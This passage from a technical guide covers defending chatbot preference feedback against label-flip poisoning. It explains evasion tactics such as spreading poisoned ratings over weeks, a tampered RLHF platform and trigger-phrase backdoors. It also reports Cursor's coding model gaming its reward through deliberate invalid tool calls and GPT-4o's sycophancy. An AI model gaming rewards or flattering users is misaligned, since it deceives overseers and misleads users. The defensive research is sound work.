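A correct label contributes ℓ'(z) with probability 1 − ε, and a flipped one contributes ℓ'(−z) with probability ε. On average, the ℓ(−z) terms cancel, leaving exactly ℓ(z). However, the correction also strengthens each label's influence. With ε = 0.3, the loss is 1.75 · ℓ(z) − 0.75 · ℓ(−z), and its gradient with respect to z has a magnitude of at least 0.75 for every label, even when the model fully agrees with it. The gradients from correct and flipped labels balance out when flips are random, but not when all the labels on a topic are false.

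The correction can also make a targeted attack stronger. If a share q of labels favours the accurate answer, the corrected loss treats that share as (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). On the example topic, where q is 0.4, setting ε = 0.3 lowers the share to 0.25, and the false answer's lead grows from 0.41 points to 1.1.

The correct flip rate for that topic is 0.6, which the method doesn't allow. Allowing it would reverse the majority's verdict, but a team would need an audit to know that the reversal was right. In the second of the two identical weeks, when the majority is honest, the same reversal would teach the model the false answer.

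### Limiting what any pair can do

Trim-K avoids judging which labels are false. It removes the K pairs whose labels could do the most damage if someone flipped them. Yang and colleagues analyse it for the simplified version of DPO described earlier, in which a label flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. The model there scores each answer by adding up weighted text features, and the size of the shift is the pair's impact score:

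s_i = β · ‖features of one answer − features of the other‖.

The score doesn't depend on which answer the label favours, so an attacker can't change it by flipping the label. The team ranks all pairs by score, deletes the top K and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them weights of

w_i = exp(−(K + 1 − rank) / τ).

A smaller τ makes down-weighting closer to deletion. Yang and colleagues tested both methods on 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit, with 48,000 labels flipped and K set to the same number. With τ = 20,000, the top-ranked pair had a weight of 0.09, and the weights rose to almost 1 at rank 48,000. The effective sample size was about 139,000, compared with 112,000 after deletion.

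They measured how far each trained model diverged from one trained by DPO on the clean labels, using lists of 100 possible answers to each prompt. A divergence of zero means no difference. Some versions also used a regularization penalty, which grows with the squared distance between the model's parameters and those of the reference model.

| Method | Random flips | Highest-impact pairs flipped | Targeted attack |
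|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without a defence | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularization only | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Regularization and Trim-K | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Regularization and Soft-Trim-K | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Provably robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

The fall from 0.155 to 0.018 is the best possible case for trimming, because the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data. Provably robust DPO, which was given the true flip rate, worked well against random flips but was by far the worst method against the targeted attack.

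The targeted attacker chose which pairs to flip so that together they pushed the model towards the opposite of what the clean data taught. Only 42% of the flipped pairs were among the highest-impact pairs, so Trim-K left the other 27,768 in place, removed the same number of correct pairs, and did worse than no defence.

Most of the protection against this attack came from regularization. Adding Trim-K reduced the divergence by a further 9.3%, and adding Soft-Trim-K reduced it by 4.9%. WDPO, a method designed for changes in who provides the preferences, did better than either, with a divergence of 0.103.

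Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far K flips can move the gradient. Let S be the sum of the K highest impact scores, and let δ be the highest score left after trimming. Calculated from the scores alone, the limit for Trim-K is

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The corresponding limit for DPO without a defence is S/N, which is never larger, so this version of the guarantee doesn't show that trimming helps.

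Large language models are also more complicated than the models in the proof, because a pair's impact changes during training. In a preliminary test with a small neural network, regularization and Trim-K together reduced the divergence from 0.213 to 0.115 when 30% of labels were flipped. Recalculating the impact scores during training reduced it further, to 0.106. Trim-K without regularization again did worse than no defence.

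Trim-K would do little in the example of 20,000 accounts. All 1,000 ratings on the attacked topic compare the same two answers, so their impact scores are equal. If the team set K to 600, it would have to remove 600 ratings at random, and about 60% of the remaining ratings would still be hostile. The method works better against an intruder who flips stored labels across many different pairs.

### What a wrong K does

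The guarantee applies only if K is at least the true number of flips, but the team loses good data if it sets K too high. When Yang and colleagues set K to 48,000 on clean data, Trim-K moved the model 0.018 away from the clean one and Soft-Trim-K moved it 0.007. Soft-Trim-K is therefore the less harmful choice when the team isn't sure that anyone is attacking.

Regularization has a drawback even when K is set correctly. In smaller tests on three datasets, each with 6,000 pairs, the targeted attacker flipped between 5% and 30% of labels. The table compares DPO with the combination of regularization and Trim-K.

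| Labels flipped | Reddit: DPO / defended | Anthropic's dialogues: DPO / defended | UltraFeedback: DPO / defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 / 0.030 | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.010 / 0.024 |
| 10% | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.034 / 0.048 | 0.024 / 0.027 |
| 20% | 0.076 / 0.038 | 0.083 / 0.066 | 0.049 / 0.029 |
| 30% | 0.110 / 0.039 | 0.120 / 0.071 | 0.071 / 0.030 |

With 5% of labels flipped, the defence at least doubled the divergence on every dataset. It was clearly worthwhile only when at least 20% were flipped, far above the 0.6% of all ratings poisoned in the example week. A team would therefore do better to use it on a topic or data source it already suspects than on all its feedback.

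In another test, the attacker always flipped 20% of labels while the assumed K ranged from 0 to 32% of pairs. With regularization, the choice of K made little difference. On the Reddit data, the divergence was 0.039 at K = 0 and 0.036 at K = 32%. Without regularization, it rose from 0.074 to 0.089.

The researchers picked the K that brought the model closest to the clean one. Only 15 of the 36 values they picked were at least 20%, the true share of false labels, so the best-performing K was a poor estimate of that share. A real team wouldn't have a clean model to compare with.

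### Earlier defences against label flips

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, tested four defences developed for other kinds of machine learning. The attackers flipped labels to raise or lower a reward model's ranking of target answers.

- Spectral outlier removal deletes pairs whose internal representations look unusual.
- High-loss removal trains a model, deletes the pairs that fit it worst and trains again.
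- Meta-Sift tries to separate clean data from poisoned data before training.
- ALIBI adds random noise to the labels and then adjusts for it statistically.

Flipping only 0.3% of the pairs in safety data for LLaMA-7B let the attack succeed almost every time. None of the three defences tested on this data made a significant difference. Wu and colleagues left out Meta-Sift because it needed too much computation at that scale. ALIBI worked better on product recommendations. With 10% of the data poisoned, it cut the success rate from 100% to about 60% for attacks that promoted a product and about 40% for attacks that demoted one.

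These 2024 results don't cover the newer methods above, but they show that a defence can work in one setting and fail in another. Wu and colleagues recommend limiting each annotator's share of the data and taking a majority vote among many ratings of the same pair. The safety dataset they used had about 330,000 pairs from only 70 annotators, so four dishonest annotators could have poisoned nearly 6% of it.

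### Repeating comparisons in online learning

Online learning updates a model while feedback is still arriving, so a false rating can affect what the model tries next. Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, propose comparing each new item m times with a fixed reference item. They assume that the attacker can change at most C of those comparisons. If a share o of the results favours the new item, the system raises it to

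o + [C/(C + m)] · (1 − o).

With m = 100 and C = 10, a result of 0.50 becomes 0.55. The increase keeps the system from giving up on a good option an attacker has marked down. It would also raise the score of a false answer an attacker was promoting, so protection against that attack requires a large m. When C is large, the number of comparisons the method needs grows in proportion to C.

In a simulated grid world, the defended system chose the best action 97.72% of the time under attack, the same rate as an ordinary system that wasn't attacked. However, the paper's settings imply about eight trillion comparisons per item, and the attacker could change only roughly one in 1.6 million of them. The simulated attacker also only marked options down. The result doesn't show that the method would work with the few ratings that a chatbot answer receives.

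### Taking a median of raters

Another approach tries to remove the incentive to lie. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that one strategic annotator can make an existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly by exaggerating a preference about something that doesn't matter to anyone.

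With k annotators, any strictly strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that the method must either follow one fixed annotator or always choose between the same two options.

Their alternative, the pessimistic median, fits a separate reward model for each annotator and takes the median of each parameter. It then chooses the main model that does best under the least favourable rewards consistent with the data. Exaggeration has less effect on a median than on an average. If five annotators give brevity values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the average and the median are 3. If the last annotator gives 50 instead, the average rises to 12 but the median stays at 3.

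This method is only approximately strategyproof, and only under an extra assumption about which behaviours the model can learn. Let d be the number of features and n the number of ratings per annotator. Leaving out logarithms, the gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), times a factor for how well the annotator's data cover all the behaviours the model could learn. For the loss in average satisfaction, only coverage of the best behaviour matters. Leaving that factor out too, the loss is at most proportional to

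√(d/k) + k · √(d/n).

The first term is the loss from using a median instead of an average. It disappears if all annotators want the same thing, but the second term remains. For one annotator, the upper limit on the loss is √(d/n), but for 40 who agree completely it is 40 times as large. Each of them would have to give 1,600 times as many ratings to bring it back down. The real loss may be smaller than these limits.

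Chatbot users who give five ratings a week don't provide enough data to fit a separate reward model for each person. For them, a strict cap on the number of ratings per account is a more practical way to count people instead of ratings.

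## Reviewing and releasing feedback in batches

Caps, trust scores, audits and weights all let some poisoned ratings through. A team gets another chance to stop them if it collects feedback into an update batch and reviews the batch before and after training on it. Attackers have already exploited systems that kept learning after release without pausing for review. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes how Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours in 2016, and how VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, misclassified samples of one ransomware family after attackers sent it many similar ones.

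### Who decides at each step

The thresholds below are starting points for the example week of 100,000 ratings. They don't come from a published standard.

| Step | Who decides | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the batch | Data engineer | A fixed time each week; later ratings wait for the next batch |
| Sign the manifest | Data engineer and security engineer | Any mismatch stops the run |
| Compare with earlier batches | Feedback analyst | Audit 20 ratings on any topic whose volume doubles or whose approval rate moves by 15 points; hold the topic back if at least 8 are wrong |
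| Train a candidate | Training engineer | Only the data, weights and code in the manifest |
| Test the candidate | Evaluation team | Stop if false or unsafe answers become 5 percentage points more common on any tested topic |
| Sign off | Release manager from outside the training team | No failed test and no unresolved objection from an expert tester |
| Release to 1% of users | Release manager | Three days without a confirmed fault |
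| Go back to the previous model | Engineer on call | One confirmed serious fault |

Several people share the decisions about each batch so that nobody can alter the data, train on it and approve the result alone. The engineer on call can restore last week's model without asking anyone, because doing so by mistake does little harm. Holding back one topic's ratings lets the rest of the batch proceed while reviewers audit the claim behind those ratings.

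### Freezing and signing the batch

To freeze a batch, the team copies the week's ratings to storage that nobody can edit. It then writes a manifest, a file that lists everything the training run will use:

- the ratings, with a count for each topic and source
- the weight on each rating, and the version of the trust scores behind it
- the training code and settings, including the random seed
- the model snapshot from which training starts.

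The manifest lists each file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one label changes the hash. The engineers sign the manifest with private keys, so an intruder who alters the ratings can't simply write a new manifest to match.

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other security agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends digital signatures for the data used in learning from human feedback. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision, and an append-only ledger should record every change. Signing the data on Monday can't reveal a label that someone flipped on Saturday, so the company's servers should hash new ratings every hour.

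Signing the data doesn't protect it if the training software changes it after loading. Entezami and Naseh (2025) built such an attack in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*. Their altered training platform used a classifier to find preference pairs about hate speech in a customer's dataset, then flipped the labels on some or all of them before training the reward model. The table shows the reward model's accuracy across all topics.

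| Share of hate-speech pairs flipped | DistilBERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Checking each topic separately should make the attack easier to see, because a customer who saw only the overall figure might blame a drop of one or two points on chance. A reward model normally agrees with most of the labels it was trained on, so if it contradicts most of the signed labels on one topic, the software has probably changed those labels. The team can also train a second reward model on the same batch with independently written software and compare the two. Entezami and Naseh did not test either check.

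### Comparing the batch with earlier ones

The analyst next counts the ratings on each topic and from each source, such as paid annotators, invited users and new accounts, and compares the counts with earlier weeks. In the example week, ratings on the attacked topic rise from 400 to 1,000, and the share that favours the accurate answer falls to 40%. Either change would trigger an audit. A news story or a faulty model release could cause the same changes, so the analyst audits the ratings before deleting any.

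An attacker who expects this comparison can spread the same 600 ratings over ten weeks. Each week, 60 poisoned ratings would join 400 honest ones, making up 13% of the topic's ratings and raising its volume by only 15%. If the volume normally varies by 20% from week to week, nobody would notice. An audit would probably miss the attack in any single week too. If honest raters are wrong 16% of the time, the attack raises the share of wrong labels on the topic to 27%, and an audit of 20 ratings would find eight or more wrong ones in only about 15% of weeks.

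The attack is much easier to detect over a longer period. Ten weeks of audits would cover 200 ratings on the topic. About 32 of them would be wrong without an attack, give or take five, compared with about 54 during the attack. To detect the attack this way, the team has to keep auditing the topic even when nothing looks unusual, and compare the results with a period before the attack began.

If the team compares each batch only with the previous one, an attack stands out only in its first week. The attacker can hide that too by starting with a few ratings and gradually adding more. A topic that grows by 10% a week doubles in a little over seven weeks without any sudden jump. The team should keep several baselines, including one at least six months old, and should not let newly accepted batches automatically replace the oldest one. An old baseline will cause more false alarms, because people's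 interests and opinions change.

Spreading out the ratings weakens the attack when enough honest people contradict it. With 400 honest ratings against 60 hostile ones, the accurate answer leads by log(400/60), or 1.9 points, no matter how many weeks of ratings the team pools. But if few people contradict the false claim, the poisoned ratings accumulate across batches, so the poison budget K has to cover every batch that still influences the model.

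### Testing what the feedback does to the model

Another way to find poisoned data is to measure its effect on a trained model. The classic method is Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which NIST's catalogue misnames "Region of Non-Interest". Nelson, Barreno and colleagues developed it in their 2008 paper *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* for SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words are typical of spam. The attacker they studied sent spam containing an entire dictionary so that the filter would associate ordinary words with spam and block legitimate email.

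RONI tests each new email before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw 20 emails for training and 50 for testing from the existing collection.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Count how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the 50 test emails.
4. Repeat this with five random draws, and reject the new email if the average increase is too large.

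Every dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average. None of the 120 ordinary spam emails reduced it by more than 4.4, so a threshold between the two caught every dictionary email without rejecting any of the ordinary spam. But RONI couldn't detect an attack on one specific future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker filled spam with words likely to appear in the bid, which had no clear effect on the test emails because none of them resembled the bid. Poisoned ratings about one company would go undetected for the same reason unless the test included questions about that company.

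RONI also doesn't transfer directly to chatbots, because one rating among 100,000 changes a language model too little to measure, whereas one email matters in a training set of 20. A team can instead test whole groups of ratings by leaving them out. For each of the ten topics whose ratings have shifted most since earlier batches, it could train an extra candidate without that topic's new ratings and compare its answers on the topic with the main candidate's. This takes ten extra training runs, which is practical if the team uses a small model or trains only a small set of added parameters.

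The team should test the main candidate on two sets of questions. The first stays the same every week, so the team can spot slow changes by comparing the candidate with the model from six months ago as well as the current one. The second covers the topics that changed most. If the current model makes a false claim in 5% of its answers and the candidate makes it in 10%, a sample of 500 answers from each is enough to distinguish the rise from chance. NIST notes that standard accuracy measures usually reveal attacks that damage a model's overall performance, but it calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

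Some systems already make release depend on a test. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a pipeline that sorts tens of millions of receipt items a day for price statistics, with a separate model for each product category. When enough new labels have accumulated, the pipeline retrains that category's model and promotes it only if it passes re-validation on items kept out of training. The paper doesn't evaluate this step.

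For chatbot feedback, the held-out items must have audited labels. If the team set aside some of the week's ratings instead, 60% of those on the attacked topic would be false. A candidate that had learned the false claim would agree with 60% of them, and an accurate one with only 40%, so the test would favour the poisoned model. Beskorovainyi acknowledges a related risk in the pricing pipeline. Once a model has passed, its predictions count as a vote on future labels, so a fault that gets through once could help later versions pass.

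Good results on held-out data can mislead even when nobody is attacking. Beskorovainyi cites another product classifier that scored 97.4% on pre-labelled test data but classified only 41.4% of spending correctly on new, unlabelled data from a discount retailer.

### How OpenAI's review missed sycophancy

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o went through several of these steps and still failed. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The combined model did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

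Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, so it had to weigh the testers' impression against good metrics, and it chose to launch.

| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 | The fault is clear; late that night, the company changes the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
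| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts going back to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

By then, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem. In it, OpenAI attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The trial with users was a weak safeguard because thumbs up and down were among its measures. Training had just pushed the model to earn more thumbs up, so a good result on that measure could mean the model had improved or had learned to flatter people. A trial needs at least one measure that the training didn't reward, such as audited accuracy.

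OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the metrics look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and, for some updates, an earlier trial with volunteers. The sign-off rule in the table above likewise lets an expert's unresolved objection stop a release.

Ratings from a small release also provide little information about rare topics. The example topic gets roughly 400,000 answers a week, so a release to 1% of users for three days would cover about 1,700 of them and bring in only one or two honest ratings. The evaluation team should therefore also read a sample of the answers, as far as the company's privacy rules allow.

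### Planting poison to test the review

If a team finds no attacks for months, either nobody attacked or its review missed the attacks. The team can find out which by planting poisoned ratings of its own and checking whether the review catches them.

1. Someone outside the review team uses test accounts to create a set of false ratings, and keeps a sealed list of them.
2. That person adds the ratings to a copy of the batch. The signed original stays unchanged.
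3. The reviewers work on the copy without knowing what it contains. Some copies contain no planted ratings, so that the team can also count false alarms.
4. The team trains a test model on whatever the reviewers let through, runs the usual tests on it and then deletes it.
5. The team opens the list, removes the planted ratings from the reviewers' decisions and applies the remaining decisions to the original.

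Step 4 matters because letting some poisoned ratings through may be harmless. If reviewers remove 500 of 600 planted ratings, whether the defence has worked depends on whether the test model still answers accurately or repeats the false claim.

A few trials can't measure the catch rate precisely. If the review stops 18 of 20 planted attacks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The team should also report results separately for sudden attacks, slow attacks, edits to stored labels and flawed code, because a good average could hide a complete failure on one of them. The test still covers only the attacks that staff have thought of.

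No published study seems to have tested a complete review in this way. The closest is *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* by Min, Lee and colleagues (2025). They flipped about 980 labels to favour long answers in one set of 15,000 preference pairs, and about 630 to favour flattering answers in another set of the same size. They then measured how well a tracing method could find the flipped labels.

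### Tracing a fault back to ratings

Their method starts with a fault in the reward model and looks for the labels that contributed most to it. The team first writes a small set of comparisons with correct labels that the faulty model gets wrong. Let g_v be the gradient of the loss on these comparisons, g_i the gradient of the loss on training label i, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves. Giving label i slightly more weight moves the model's parameters in the direction −H⁻¹g_i. The loss on the correct comparisons therefore changes at the rate

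influence of label i = −g_v · H⁻¹g_i.

A positive value means that the label makes the fault worse.

The researchers checked how often a randomly chosen planted label had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen untouched one. This happened 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Guessing would give 50%, and the other scoring methods they tried gave about 60%. Influence scoring also caught more planted labels than GPT-4o did at the same false-positive rate.

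They then applied it to the original dataset, without planted labels. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 highest-scoring labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. The reviewers judged 38 of the high-scoring labels to be correct, so the scores are useful for choosing what to audit but not for deleting ratings automatically.

Fifty correct comparisons were enough for good results, but the comparisons had to resemble the training data. With comparisons from a different dataset, the planted label scored higher only 62% of the time. A team investigating a false claim should therefore write its comparisons in the style of its users' questions.

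Exact influence scores would take far too much computation for a large model. Min and colleagues used an approximation of H⁻¹ and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Preparing 100,000 labels, as many as in the example week, took 11.1 hours, and calculating their influence then took about 92 seconds. A company could do the preparation after every training run and then start tracing within minutes of a complaint. The errors in the approximation may grow with the size of the model. The method also traces the reward model's behaviour, which affects what the chatbot writes only indirectly.

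Adding up the scores by account could help separate an attack from honest mistakes. If most of the harmful influence comes from 60 accounts that signed up in the same week, the team has good reason to suspect an attack. If it comes from thousands of unrelated accounts, many people may be making the same mistake.

### Why removal means retraining

Once the team has found the poisoned ratings, it may not be able to cancel their effect without training the model again. Machine unlearning methods try to do this by adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of these methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2. They gave each method the exact list of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the original training compute, but no method removed every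 kind of poison.

Broad damage was easier to repair than targeted damage. When 1,250 poisoned images among 50,000 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, further training on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% after retraining from scratch. Further training usually failed against attacks on particular images. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves a model further than ordinary data does, and in directions that clean data hardly affects. Their experiments with simpler models supported both explanations.

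*MUBox* (2025), a broader comparison of unlearning methods, includes attacks that flip labels and finds that how well unlearning works varies a lot with the type of attack and its settings. One method kept the image classifier accurate when it had to remove 2,500 poisoned examples but not when it had to remove 5,000. None of these experiments used human ratings or a modern chatbot, so unlearning may work better or worse with those. A team should test unlearning on planted poison before relying on it.

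The safer course is to return to a snapshot from before the first suspect rating, then retrain on the later batches without the suspect ratings. The manifests show which snapshot and batches to use. Snapshots need little storage. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a year of weekly snapshots would need 832 gigabytes.

Retraining removes only the poison that the team has identified. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poison left in the data teaches the new model the same behaviour. How much this matters depends again on whether honest ratings contradict the poison. If the team finds 540 of the 600 hostile ratings on the example topic, the 400 honest ones easily outweigh the other 60. But if an attacker has planted 1,000 pairs with a trigger phrase and the team finds 80% of them, the remaining 200 are nearly as many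 as the 212 carefully chosen pairs that were enough in the experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues. The team should therefore remove related ratings by account and by claim, even those that no check flagged.

Later batches also need review. The poisoned model made the false claim more often while it was in use, so some honest users will have believed and approved it. Their ratings would help bring the claim back. Auditing the claim itself deals with both these honest ratings and the malicious ones.

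### What a week's delay costs

With weekly batches, a rating waits 3.5 days on average before review starts. If review and training take two days and the small release takes three, a rating will affect all users after an average of 8.5 days. Honest corrections are delayed as long as poisoned ratings, and users keep getting the wrong answer in the meantime.

Learning from users can be much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions to the model's work. Cursor collects reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model, tests it for serious regressions and releases the new version, all in about five hours. In a comparison test with users, the improved model's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied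 follow-up messages fell by 3.1%.

The company updates Tab even faster. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its suggestions have a 28% higher acceptance rate.

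Cursor's main argument for fast updates is that its training method estimates how to improve a model from that model's own recent behaviour. Once the model changes, the old data describe the previous version, and training on them for too long can make the new version worse. DPO and KTO can learn from a fixed dataset, so a weekly delay harms them less. Neither of Cursor's articles compares fast updates with slow ones, so the reported gains don't show how much the speed contributed.

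The articles also don't discuss hostile users, but they describe faults that arose without any. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Cursor noticed the second problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and corrected the reward in both cases. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users make such faults harder to hide. This is plausible when a fault annoys users, but a security flaw planted in working code may go unnoticed for months.

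A company can use different delays for different kinds of feedback. It could update daily from feedback on formatting or on whether people accept a suggestion, and keep weekly batches for feedback on facts, health and security. For an urgent factual error, it can change the model's standing instructions within hours, as OpenAI did to reduce sycophancy, while the ratings go through the normal review.

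Daily batches would cut the average wait before review to half a day, but they would weaken the review or require more work. If the team spread its weekly audits over seven days, the 20 audited ratings on each topic would become about three a day, too few to detect anything but the crudest attack. Auditing 20 a day would take seven times as much work. A weekly schedule also isn't especially slow compared with normal practice. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, or about one every ten weeks.

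### What official texts require

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is a reference work with no legal force. To defend against targeted poisoning, it suggests restricting access to training data, checking and cleaning the data, and keeping records that prove where the data came from. It presents tracing as an extra layer of defence against attacks that get past these measures.

The joint guidance that NSA published in May 2025 is also advisory and is aimed mainly at organisations that use AI systems, but it is more specific about feedback. It calls for verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model, and for protecting feedback as carefully as any other training data. A team that signs its batches and tests every candidate would be following this advice, but the guidance sets no thresholds and doesn't specify how long a batch should wait.

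Article 15 of the EU AI Act creates legal duties only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because it learns from ratings. Providers of high-risk systems must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs will distort what it learns next. Providers can choose their methods.

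The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so a company should check which date now applies to its system.

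## How the defences affect whose feedback counts

Any defence that gives some ratings less weight also changes whose judgements the model learns from. User coverage is how fully the training feedback represents the model's users, and every step described so far can reduce it. Phone verification shuts out people who want to stay anonymous, and a cap limits the people who know most about a topic. A prior that starts newcomers near zero gives occasional users little influence. Trust scores based on agreement favour people who think like the majority, and consistency checks are more likely to misread feedback written in dialect, unusual wording or a second language.

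### An average that hides a group

The check in the example week wrongly flags 5% of honest ratings. Suppose one group, such as people writing in a second language, gives 10% of the honest ratings, and the check flags 15% of theirs but only 3.9% of everyone else's.

| | Honest ratings | Wrongly flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 9,940 | 1,491 | 15% |
| Everyone else | 89,460 | 3,479 | 3.9% |
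| All | 99,400 | 4,970 | 5% |

The group supplies 30% of the honest ratings that the check flags, but a team that measured only the overall rate would see the 5% it expected.

If flagged ratings have a weight of 0.1, the group's share of the honest weight falls only from 10% to 9.1%. The loss grows when several steps affect the same people. Suppose phone verification also drives away 30% of the group's ratings and 10% of everyone else's, and the average trust score is 0.73 in the group and 0.81 elsewhere. If these effects are independent, the group keeps 44% of its original weight while everyone else keeps 70%, and the group's share falls to 6.5%.

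Such a loss can reverse what the model learns on a topic that matters to the group. Suppose the group's members give 55 of 100 ratings and favour one answer, while the other 45 ratings favour another. After the same losses, the group has only 43% of the weight, so the model learns to prefer the minority's answer, even though nobody has attacked it.

### Filters that remove dissenters instead of spammers

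In *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether common reliability scores can distinguish spammers, who answer without doing the task properly, from people with unusual opinions. They considered 22 datasets but could use only two, mostly because the others did not identify the spammers or were no longer available.

- In DICES-350, 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations on a three-point scale. Its creators had identified 19 of them as spammers.
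- In a survey about crowdwork, 207 workers answered 16 questions on a seven-point scale. The researchers who ran it had identified 40 as spammers.

The team compared three scores with a random baseline. MACE estimates how likely each annotator is to give the correct answer instead of following a habit, such as always choosing "no". CrowdTruth measures how closely each annotator agrees with the others, and penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items. The third score averages an annotator's agreement with each of the others, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance.

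For each score, the researchers removed more and more of the lowest-scoring people and counted how many people this correctly classified as spammers or genuine. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa worked best when they removed only the lowest 2–4%, while CrowdTruth quickly did worse than removing nobody. On the crowdwork survey, no method beat removing nobody at any threshold. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing a genuine person subtracts one, so at least half of the people each method removed from the survey must have been genuine.

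Filtering also narrowed the range of opinion in the data. All three methods reduced entropy, a measure of how evenly answers spread across the options, and CrowdTruth reduced it fastest. Each item's average rating also eventually moved away from the genuine annotators' average. On the survey, it moved little while the filters removed fewer than 5% of people, then moved further as they removed more.

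Experiments with simulated spammers help explain this. All three methods could find spammers who answered at random, but they mostly missed those who always gave the dataset's most common answer, because such spammers agree with other people fairly often. MACE found all of them in DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so spammers who always chose it looked competent.

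Most of the real spammers were statistically indistinguishable from genuine annotators, and the rest gave unusually uniform answers. That uniformity probably comes partly from how the dataset's creators identified spammers. According to *DICES Dataset* (2023), they removed people for reasons that included giving every conversation the same label.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators based on their answers alone. They also suggest using other evidence, such as time spent, past record and test questions with verifiable answers. Neither dataset contained deliberate attackers. A limit that suits a pool with 15–19% spammers is also far too high for the example, where removing 5% of the 20,000 accounts would exclude 1,000, at least 940 of them honest.

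*On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* warns that excluding inattentive people from an experiment can bias the result if the outcome under study affects how attentive they are. Agreement scores have this problem more directly, because the opinion a team wants to measure affects whether the person who holds it stays in the data.

### How much disagreement is legitimate

Much of the disagreement in preference data isn't error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of answers. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs to identify the causes. The table shows the main ones, and a pair could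 have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Multiplying the figures suggests that errors in the answers contributed to disagreement in only 5–6% of all pairs. This estimate is rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately about which causes applied. A team that treated every minority label as suspect would still mostly flag people who like shorter answers or read the prompt differently.

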